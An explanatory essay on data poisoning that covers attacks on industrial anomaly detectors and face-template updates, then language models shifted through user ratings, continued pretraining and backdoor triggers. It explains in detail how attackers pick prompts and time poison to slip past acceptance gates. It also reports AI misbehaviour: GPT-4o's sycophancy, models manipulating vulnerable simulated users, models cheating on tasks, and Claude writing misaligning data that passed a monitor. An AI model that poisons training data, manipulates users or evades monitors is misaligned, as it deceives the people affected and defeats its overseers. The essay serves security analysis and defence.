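| Tank 3, set very high (second case) | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tank 3, lowered slowly | 0.1 | 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
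| Tank 4, set low | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |

Interpolation hid six of the seven attacks at every sequence length. For two of the attacks on tank 1, the model included the same four sensors that had blocked the poison in 2020, so adding related sensors is not a reliable defense.

It is hard to say which change between the studies mattered most. In 2020 the false readings came from the recorded attacks, some of which went far outside the normal range. In 2021 Kravchik and colleagues created the attacks by altering clean recordings, and the false readings differed from the true ones by at most the width of the normal range. They also scaled the data differently and changed how they retrained the model.

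At the default threshold of 0.2, the two slow attacks needed only one or two poisoned samples at every sequence length, so Kravchik and colleagues retested them at 0.1. They also found that an operator could lower the threshold to 0.05 without causing false alarms on this plant's data. The default was therefore four times as high as it needed to be, and much of the attacker's success depended on that extra margin.

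Longer sequences also made poisoning harder, probably because a false reading then has to fit more of the readings before and after it. They made detection only slightly worse. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number (1 is perfect), fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40.

Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors side by side on artificial signals, one with sequences of 2 readings and one with sequences of 22. For the larger of two attacks, an attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to succeed against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone and 62 against both together. The original training set was only as large as ten poisoned samples, so the attack on both detectors required about six times as much poisoned data as original data.

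On the artificial signals, both methods could make the detector accept any attack that its output range permitted, given unlimited time. Kravchik and colleagues considered such long attacks impractical because a human operator might notice them and ordinary changes in the plant (concept drift) would make old poisoned data ineffective.

### When the plant reacts to the poison

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) attacked a simulated chemical plant whose automatic controllers adjust the valves in response to sensor readings. They used a simulation because recorded data cannot show how a working plant reacts to false readings.

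One of their attacks adds a fixed amount to the measured flow of liquid out of a tank. The controllers respond by partly closing a valve, so liquid builds up. When the false readings stop, the controllers detect that the flow is too low and open the valve. Liquid then rushes into the next tank, which overfills and forces the plant to shut down. The shutdown happens in a different part of the plant and after the tampering has ended.

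Poisoning the detector beforehand was difficult because each poisoned sample also disturbed the plant, which could change other readings in ways that raised an alarm or could trigger the shutdown too early. Kravchik and colleagues trained one model to predict how the other sensors would react and another to predict whether a disturbance would cause a shutdown. With these models, interpolation succeeded in all four attacks they tried, using 4 to 11 poisoned samples. Without poisoning, the attacks caused 73 to 349 alerts each. After poisoning, three caused none, and the fourth caused 71, all just before the shutdown.

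This is stronger evidence than the recorded data could give, but the attack took a lot of preparation. Kravchik and colleagues searched through many simulated runs to find the four attacks and train the two prediction models. An attacker would need a similarly accurate simulation of the target plant or would have to experiment on the plant itself.

They also tested attackers who know less about the detector. The poison usually still worked when the attacker assumed a shorter sequence than the detector used, but usually failed when the attacker assumed a longer one. When the operator used a different training algorithm, 28% or 40% of the successful poisonings still worked, depending on the algorithm. In 70 set-ups, poison designed for the autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional network, a different type of neural network. It reduced that network's error on the target attack, but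 not enough to hide the attack.

At least in the tests with different sequence lengths, Kravchik and colleagues added all the poisoned samples at once instead of requiring each one to pass the detector's check. An attacker who has to get every sample past an unfamiliar detector would probably do worse.

### Face templates that update themselves

A face recognition system stores a summary of each user's face, called a template, and compares later images with it. Faces change with age and lighting varies, so some systems update the template with new images that closely match it. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) examined whether an attacker could use these updates to replace another user's template with the attacker's own.

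The template in their system was the average of ten images, so the centroid mathematics applies almost directly. The attacker claims to be the victim and presents a series of artificial faces, each slightly closer to the attacker's own. These could be printed pictures held up to the camera. Eventually the system accepts the attacker's real face as the victim's.

Biggio and colleagues simulated this attack for all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim among 40 people. Most takeovers took 10 to 20 images if each new image replaced part of the old average, and many more if the system kept all past images. The attacker benefited even before completing the takeover. With the faster-updating template, the system accepted the attacker's real face about 1% of the time before the attack, 10% to 20% of the time after five images, and close to half the time for most victims after ten. After five images,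 the victims could still log in about as often as before, so they would have had little reason to suspect anything. After ten, the system rejected most of them noticeably more often.

The system updated the template only when a new image matched it more closely than any impostor had in a set of test images, which is a stricter standard than the one for logging in. An attacker who can produce images that match as closely as required can still pass this check. Honest users' images varied naturally, and for most of these users the system never updated the template.

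Biggio and colleagues simulated only attack images, with no honest logins to pull the template back. Leaving those out would usually exaggerate the danger, but in this system the gate would have rejected most honest images anyway.

Earlier work on this attack assumed that the attacker knew the victim's template and the system's thresholds. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Roli, 2013) reported that the attack also works with several templates per user, other ways of comparing faces, and more realistic limits on what the attacker knows. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2020) described an attacker who knows neither the template nor the thresholds and can only present things to the sensor. This attacker constructs intermediate samples that gradually move from their own template to the victim's. The system eventually accepts the attacker, while the victim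 can still log in. Lovisotto and Eberz note that consumer products already update templates in this way.

### Conditions for success

In all these systems, the attacker needs a chain of inputs that leads from normal data to the target. Each input must pass the current check, and after each retraining the model must still work well enough on legitimate data to avoid suspicion. For face templates, the chain is a straight line from one face to another. For the PCA detector, it is a series of small turns toward the target flow. In a plant, the chain may break because a false reading must agree with sensors the attacker does not control. It broke for large attacks in the 2020 tests, and for one of the seven in 2021 when the sequences were long and the threshold was low.

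The effect of tightening the gate depends on whether such a chain exists. If it does, the steps get smaller and the attack takes longer, as with the face templates. If the false readings conflict with the rest of the data, a tight enough gate can stop the attack completely, as a lower threshold did for some attacks on the water plant. An operator can find out how far the threshold can be lowered by reducing it until clean data start to cause false alarms, although this leaves less room for legitimate change.

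The attacker's share of the data also differs between systems. On the backbone network, honest traffic kept arriving throughout the attack, and a modest amount of well-timed chaff was enough because PCA responds to variance. In a plant, someone who controls a sensor supplies all of its readings, so no honest data from that sensor can correct the model. Kloft and Laskov's limit for an attacker with a small share gives no protection there, and the operator has to rely on the other sensors.

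An attacker's knowledge matters more against neural networks than against a simple average. Nelson's attacker could do well by watching a single link, and the attacker in the study by Lovisotto and colleagues did not need to see the victim's template. The plant attackers needed a copy of the detector to test each step on, and their poison failed when the real detector had a different design. None of these tests on neural detectors took place in a working plant, where an attacker would get few chances to practise.

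## Shifting a language model through user ratings

A person who rates a chatbot's answers has less control over its training data than the attackers had over the detectors' data. Nelson's attacker decided how much traffic to send, and the attacker in the water plant studies could choose what one sensor reported. A chatbot's user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the response, so the user can only make the model more or less likely to repeat something it has already produced.

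### The gate, the window and the attacker's share

Developers usually screen a chatbot's training data and then test the finished model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps for the models behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, thins out prompts that closely resemble one another, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. After training, the new model has to do well on a set of tests. Meta then typically runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a random tenth of users for a week and comparing their behaviour with that of another tenth who keep the old model.

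Thinning out similar prompts would probably hinder an attacker who sent the same prompt thousands of times. But the 3% cap applies to characters, not to users, and none of these filters checks whether a rating is honest.

The honesty of user feedback would be hard to check automatically, because the most useful feedback tells the model something it could not work out alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took responses that real users had complained about and asked models to improve them. The larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% without it. In cases where only the response written with the complaint had fixed the problem, a strong model acting as judge preferred that response 34% of the time. These figures are rough, since human annotators often disagreed with the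 automatic check of whether a real problem had been fixed. When the experimenters planted the errors themselves, which made checking more reliable, the judge still chose correctly only 55% of the time.

A developer who discards feedback that a model finds unconvincing would therefore lose much of what makes feedback worth collecting, while a developer who accepts it also lets in an attacker's. (The complaints in this study were written out, and a bare thumbs-down gives a judge even less to go on.)

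The training window depends on which model each update starts from. Meta trains every version of its character model from the same published model, Llama 3.1, so a bad update does not pass directly into the next version's weights. Old judgements still persist, because the separate models that predict people's preferences train on all the batches collected so far. Cursor, which makes a code editor, instead repeatedly adjusts the weights of its current model, so the effects of an update remain until later training removes them.

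Developers also have good reasons to favour recent data. Nie and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether their training prompts came from the latest model's conversations or from older ones. The newer prompts raised their measure of active users' engagement by 10.6%. Preferences also changed between batches. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 matched people's preferences 72.5% of the time on that month's batch but only 57.2% on October's. The same kind of concept drift leads operators to retrain detectors.

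The attacker's share is the hardest of the three to estimate, because few people rate anything. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI assistant received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a response. To train a model that predicts these reactions, they assembled a million examples and raised the proportion with hearts to 10%. At the natural rate, those 100,000 hearts would come from about 100 million messages. Someone who added 1,000 hearts to a pool of that size would have rated 0.001% of the messages but supplied about 1% of the hearts.

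Honest ratings may do little to correct this, because most of them concern other subjects. Ratings of recipes mostly change how a model writes recipes, and they undo a shift in what it says about an obscure company or drug only to the extent that the same weights affect both. Honest users could vote down a false claim once the model starts to repeat it, but people who ask about an unfamiliar subject often cannot tell that the answer is wrong.

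### Which products learn from their users

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have published accounts of training deployed models on users' reactions. Their updates range from a few a year to several a day.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after the model's May 2024 launch, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At least one update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly as a training reward. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month.

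Cursor updates its models much faster. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. In 2025 they took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one, while most other providers, they wrote, released a new model every few months. By 2026 the company had extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running automatic tests for serious regressions.

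| Product | What users supply | How often the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs up and thumbs down | Five major updates in a year |
| Meta's AI characters | Conversations, thumbs up, whether the user carries on | Eight versions in about nine months |
| Cursor Composer | Reactions to its work on code | Up to every five hours |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |

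The products also differ in how directly a reaction affects the weights. Cursor uses users' reactions as the reward. Meta gets the main signal for its character models from trained annotators, and uses predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose which responses go into the training set. An attacker therefore faces more human judgement when rating Meta's characters than when accepting and rejecting suggestions in Cursor.

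A very short update cycle leaves people little time to examine each version, but it exposes a bad version to real users quickly and makes it easy to replace. A five-hour cycle also lets an attacker check several times a day how far the model has shifted. The plant attackers could get this feedback only by building a copy of the detector.

### What one rating does to the model

Two common methods train a model directly on ratings. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes single responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes pairs in which someone preferred one response to the other. Both start from the same quantity, which compares the model in training, π, with the frozen reference model:

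r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The value of r is zero if the two models are equally likely to give the response, and positive if the new model is more likely to give it.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. For one rated response, the KTO loss is

1 − σ(f · β · [r(x, y) − z₀])

The rating f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model. The term z₀ is the KL divergence between the two models on that prompt. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as r rises, so training makes the response more likely, while a thumbs-down has the opposite effect.

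For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β · [r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)])

This depends only on the difference between the two responses.

A rating has the most effect on a response that the model gives only some of the time. Suppose the model answers a prompt with A with probability p and otherwise with B, and a user votes A up and B down. Each vote changes the log-odds of A, ln[p/(1 − p)]. A thumbs-up on A raises them in proportion to 1 − p, and a thumbs-down on B raises them in proportion to p. The user sees A in a fraction p of the responses and B in the rest, so the average push per rating is proportional to

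p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half. When p is 1% or 99%, it is about 25 times smaller. At 1%, the user hardly ever gets to reward A, and a vote against B changes little because B is nearly certain. At 99%, there is almost nothing left to gain. (The calculation applies at the start of training, when the new model and the reference model are still identical.)

An attacker therefore looks for a prompt that makes the model give the wanted response about half the time. Ratings cannot reinforce a response the model never gives.

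The developer's choice of reward can also create weak points. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate their method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, so showing a suggestion earns a positive reward on average only if users accept it more than 25% of the time. If honest programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time, attackers who always accept it can push the overall rate past 25% by making up just over 6% of the people who see it. Training then starts to favour showing it. If honest users accept a suggestion only 2% of the time, attackers would have to make up more than 23% of the people who see it.

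### Planting claims with ratings alone

People have tried to corrupt chatbots through their public interfaces for at least a decade. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversation, on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Some of the worst posts were phrases that users had told it to repeat, so the episode is weak evidence about what Tay learned.

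*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of whether ratings alone can change what a model asserts. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate the answers. They word a prompt so that the model must choose between a true statement and a false one, then rate the false one favorably whenever it appears. Three models gave the false statement often enough for an attacker to use: GPT-5 in 43% of cases, the smaller Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%, and Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in 68%.

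In their main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of rated responses. They then asked the model about the subject without the attacker's special wording.

For invented animals, the researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that treated the animal as real and one that did not. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the plain question to the end of each prompt. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

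Random guessing between two statements is wrong half the time, so the 51% result shows only that the model lost its preference for the true statement. The 65% and 81% results show a preference for the false one.

In open-ended answers, the results varied widely by subject. When Hillel and colleagues rewarded programs that left out a standard security check, the model omitted it in 60% of its solutions to ordinary programming questions. The invented animals and the false news almost never appeared in open-ended answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false claims in 16% of answers, but an attacker could not realistically supply half of a large chatbot's training data.

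KTO itself can teach a model false facts. When Hillel and colleagues let the attacker write the training examples directly, with plain questions and false answers, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of free-form answers. The user-only attack is probably less effective because the model only partly applies what it learns from a contrived prompt to normal questions.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between two things it already does is easier than making it assert something it has learned is untrue. Zephyr, for example, had presumably seen a lot of careless code during its original training. If they are right, ratings threaten a model's habits, such as its tone, default choices and refusals, more than its knowledge of facts, but they tested only one habit.

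### Numbers and dilution

Attack success in the financial news test depended mainly on how many poisoned examples there were, and much less on their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. An attacker with that share could move Kloft and Laskov's centroid by at most about a hundredth of its radius. (Research on poisoned training text has found a similar dependence on absolute numbers.)

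A centroid is an average, so each extra honest point reduces the influence of every attack point. Fine-tuning instead makes a long series of small changes to the model's weights, and in a single pass through the data each poisoned example contributes about the same change however many other examples there are. Ordinary examples cancel that change only if they move the weights in the opposite direction. Hillel and colleagues suspect that most of them move the weights in unrelated directions, although they did not measure this.

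Limiting the attacker's share therefore protects a language model less than it protects a centroid, at least when honest users rarely discuss the target. Collecting only a small sample of the ratings helps more. If a developer trains on one in every hundred rated conversations, an attacker needs about 20,000 ratings to get 200 into the training set, and more if the developer removes near-duplicates.

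### What the experiment leaves open

The attack worked much less well with DPO. The model chose the false statement about the invented animals in 11% of multiple-choice tests, against 5% before training, and repeated it in 5% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The training method seems to matter a great deal, but only one DPO set-up was tested, so the difference may not hold under other settings.

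The experiment also trained directly on ratings. If the developer instead uses a separate model to predict ratings, an attacker has to mislead that model first, and the chatbot then has to produce the false claim during training to be rewarded for it. Meta's selection rule might accidentally help the attacker. Nie and colleagues prioritize prompts on which the model's responses receive widely differing scores, because those are the most informative, and a prompt to which the model gives two very different answers could easily qualify.

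Hillel and colleagues trained each model only once, so their result shows that a small number of accepted inputs can shift a model, but not that small shifts add up over many updates. The formula 2p(1 − p) gives one reason to expect that they could. If an update raises the probability of a response from 1% to 5%, the attacker sees it five times as often in the next round, and each rating has, on average, nearly five times the effect. But honest users also see it five times as often and may vote against it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether honest users can recognise the response as wrong.

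### Drift without an attacker

Honest ratings can also shift a model in ways its developer did not want. Han and colleagues trained versions of the Meta AI assistant partly to attract Love reactions and tested them on real users. The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more Love reactions, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished.

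Ratings also push a model toward refusing less, because users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one. The model that Han and colleagues trained to predict hearts sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they left the data largely unfiltered, including examples from hostile users. They relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias, but the safety score still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. Thousands of users who are annoyed by refusals can therefore shift a model in the same direction as an attacker who wants to remove them.

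The training data can also change as the model changes, which would greatly extend an attacker's reach against a centroid detector. Nie and colleagues tried to stop their character model from using more and more emojis by hiding emojis from the model that scored its responses. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was imitating earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. Earlier versions of the model wrote half of each conversation, so a habit in one version becomes part of the next version's data even if no user has rewarded it.

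A filter on training data caused a drift in Cursor's Composer model, which issues commands to other programs. The training system originally discarded every example that contained an invalid command. A failed task normally earned a negative reward, but an invalid command earned nothing, so training increased the number of invalid commands on tasks that the model was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A detector has a similar weakness when it discards the honest data that would have corrected it.

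In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate those who were easy to influence. This happened even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, and the models behaved normally with the rest. Such a change would hardly affect an average over all users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best documented case in a widely used product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users to please them. OpenAI reported that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

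In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, published on May 2, is more cautious. The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believed the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

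The update's results on OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before release, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so a model trained to get approval would tend to do well on it. Meta had a comparable failure with the twelfth version of its character model. The preference model trained on user conversations rated its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues have since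 treated a large gap between the two scores, or a score above 65%, as a warning. They also decided not to use predicted thumbs-ups as a direct training reward, partly because users often give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the effect without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said behaviour problems could now block a release even when the user data looked good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argued that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

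The episode lasted less than a week, largely because the change was abrupt. Users could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier, and OpenAI had a recent version it trusted. If the same shift had arrived in small steps over a year of updates, each version would have seemed close to the last, and the company would have had to decide how far back to go.

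## Poisoned text in continued training

Developers often train a released language model further on newly collected text to teach it about recent events or a specialised field. Researchers call this continued pretraining because it repeats the prediction task of the model's original training. Someone who publishes a web page can influence the model through this training without having an account or giving ratings, provided the page reaches the developer's collection and passes its filters.

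The publisher also chooses the words, so a web page, unlike a rating, can introduce a claim that the model has never made.

### How much text changes a fact

Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and the model gives the false one with probability p. Training on a text with the false answer raises that answer's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, and training on a text with the true answer lowers them in proportion to p. If a share ν of the new texts on this question are false, the average push is

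ν(1 − p) − (1 − ν)p = ν − p

Training raises p while it is below ν and lowers it when it is above. After enough training, p settles near ν, and the model gives the false answer about as often as the new texts do. Honest data eventually stop the movement, as they do with a centroid. The push from published text is strongest when the model hardly ever gives the false answer, which is when the average push from ratings, 2p(1 − p), almost disappears.

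As with ratings, ν is the attacker's share of the data on that one question, so obscure subjects are the easiest to target.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, ran an experiment that allows a rough check. They paired each of 52 well-established facts, such as the atomic number of gold, with a plausible false answer, and wrote both versions in the styles of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. They then trained four versions of the open language model Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mixtures in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts were false. Each run lasted about 12,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), and the false share stayed constant.

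With a 10% share, 5% to 9% of the models' answers were false afterwards. With a 50% share, 27% to 33% were false, and with 90% or more, over 55% were. The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for shares of 50% and up, but the detailed results don't support that. Another quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. Excluding those, the percentage of false answers was close to the share itself (ν), at about 11% for the 3-billion-parameter model with a 10% share and a little under half across the models with a 50% share.

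### Why beliefs flip suddenly

Although the models were exposed to false text at a steady rate, the number of facts on which a model preferred the false answer often stayed level over many checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and then rose quickly. When all the text was false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps.

Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays hidden until exposure passes a threshold, then takes over. This pattern may partly reflect their measure, which records only which of two answers the model finds more likely and so changes only when the two probabilities cross. Suppose the log-odds of a false answer start at −4 and rise by 0.5 with each update. Its probability rises from 2% to 12% after four updates, 50% after eight and 88% after twelve. The log-odds move as smoothly as a centroid, but a model that always gives its more likely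 answer is right through the seventh update and wrong from the ninth.

Measurements inside the 3-billion-parameter model partly fit this account. Churina and colleagues estimated which answer was favoured by each of the layers through which the model processes text. After 100 steps of entirely false text, the last layer favoured the true answer by 0.5 on average, measured in log-odds. After about 1,160 steps it favoured the false answer by 4.8, and at the end by 7.3. When half the text was false, the shift was slow, and the last layer favoured the false answer by 0.6 halfway through and 1.5 at the end. The training schedule made the largest adjustments near the start, which partly explains the early jump under full poisoning.

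The change appeared mainly in the late layers. For the question of which animal runs fastest, the poisoned model ranked "cheetah" above "tiger" through roughly the first 26 layers, then reversed the order. Copying intermediate results from a clean model into a poisoned one restored the right answer in at most 56.8% of cases, and worked less well when the false preference was stronger.

Sudden flips make it hard for an attacker to judge progress. The attacker in Kloft and Laskov's theory could calculate the centre's position after every point. But a publisher who questions a new release and gets the right answer cannot tell whether the model is close to flipping or never trained on the pages. If the developer releases a new model every few months, the publisher also has to wait that long between checks.

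A developer can see more because they can read the model's probabilities. By tracking the log-odds between true and false answers for a list of important facts, they could notice a drift toward a false answer before the answer changed. A test that counts right answers would not detect the drift until then. Tracking log-odds works only for facts on the list, however, and although Churina and colleagues recommend comparing competing answers in this way, they did not test how much warning it would give.

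The poisoned models also changed in other ways that a developer would probably notice. They did much worse on a test of everyday reasoning, while training without false text had only a modest effect on that test. Their scores for truthfulness and harmlessness barely changed. Early in training they gave fluent explanations for false answers, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later the explanations became repetitive and broke down. However, the training text covered only the 52 facts, whereas a real update would mix such claims into far more text on other subjects. The share of false text also did not rise from one update to the next, so the experiment did not test a gradual drift attack.

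### Why 250 documents can be enough

For some targets, honest text does not counteract the poisoning at all. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

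The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

The calculation for a single fact suggests why the extra clean text made so little difference. Only the attacker's documents contain the trigger, so ν is effectively 100% for text that follows it, however large the rest of the collection is. The attack then depends on whether the model sees enough examples to learn the association. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset any dilution.

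In their closest test to continued pretraining, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

An attacker needed more examples when many of them appeared in the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack works only after the model has trained on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps. Nelson, analyzing the centroid, also found that spreading an attack out reduces the data required. This probably matters little to an attacker who publishes pages on the web, because a few hundred pages scattered through billions would rarely appear in the same step.

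Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch over at least 1,700 steps, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues separately poisoned the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, teaching Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on this attack. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training.

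These results involve gibberish and a change of language, which are simple behaviours tied to phrases that nobody else uses. They do not show that 250 pages can change what a model says about a well-known subject. A false claim about such a subject has to compete with true statements, and in the *Layer of Truth* experiment a 10% share had little effect.

The effect of a backdoor attack can also depend on the share of training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned documents. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that made a model express fondness for one subject whenever the user mentioned another. Its effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, and it worked equally well with 2,000 among 5,000 and with 4,000 among 10,000.

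### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clean data can sometimes help the attacker in a language model, unlike in a centroid detector. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for requests that contained a certain user name. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined data answered 72% of questions in German when the name was present and none when it was absent.

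Their explanation concerns what the model can tell apart. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together. The task is the more prominent of the two, so the model associates German with number lists, and this has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists rule out the task as the cause and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the hidden trait that appears when the trigger is present is

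L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 63%, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 76%. Adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%.

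The experiments mostly followed this pattern. When general instructions replaced all the clean lists, the model stopped answering in German. It also needed about 500 poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean ones. The formula does not explain why another model, Gemma, could learn the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

The effect was smaller in a test with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on simple tasks, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Developers sometimes add such instructions so that a model learns to cheat only when told to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with its developers' intentions, such as harmful advice) 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training set was clean, the rate under that instruction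 was 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction stayed near its original level. These are the highest rates reached in each run, so they probably overstate the typical effect.

Clean data often weaken poison. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which attackers who supplied less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked for all requests. The strengthening effect needs a trigger and clean examples of the same kind. Clarke and colleagues found it in small models, nearly always with fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and they did not test pretraining.

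It still exposes a weakness in an acceptance gate that judges each batch separately. A developer could train a test copy on a suspicious batch, find no change and accept the batch, and the ordinary data in the full training set could then activate the poison. Clarke and colleagues always mixed poisoned and ordinary data in one run, so it is unclear whether clean data from a later update would also activate it.

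Inspecting the examples themselves can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude write training data that would misalign a small research model but pass a monitor similar to those the company uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The monitor was one of several defences, and Anthropic never deployed the resulting models.

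Claude could practise against the monitor, an advantage that the attackers in the water plant studies also had. Someone who publishes pages for an unknown developer's crawler can't practise against the developer's filter, but an insider, a data supplier or anyone with a copy of the filter might be able to.

### Attempts to seed the web

The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models through published text is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in one year. Several research groups infer from the way the network operates that the articles are meant for chatbots and web crawlers more than for people.

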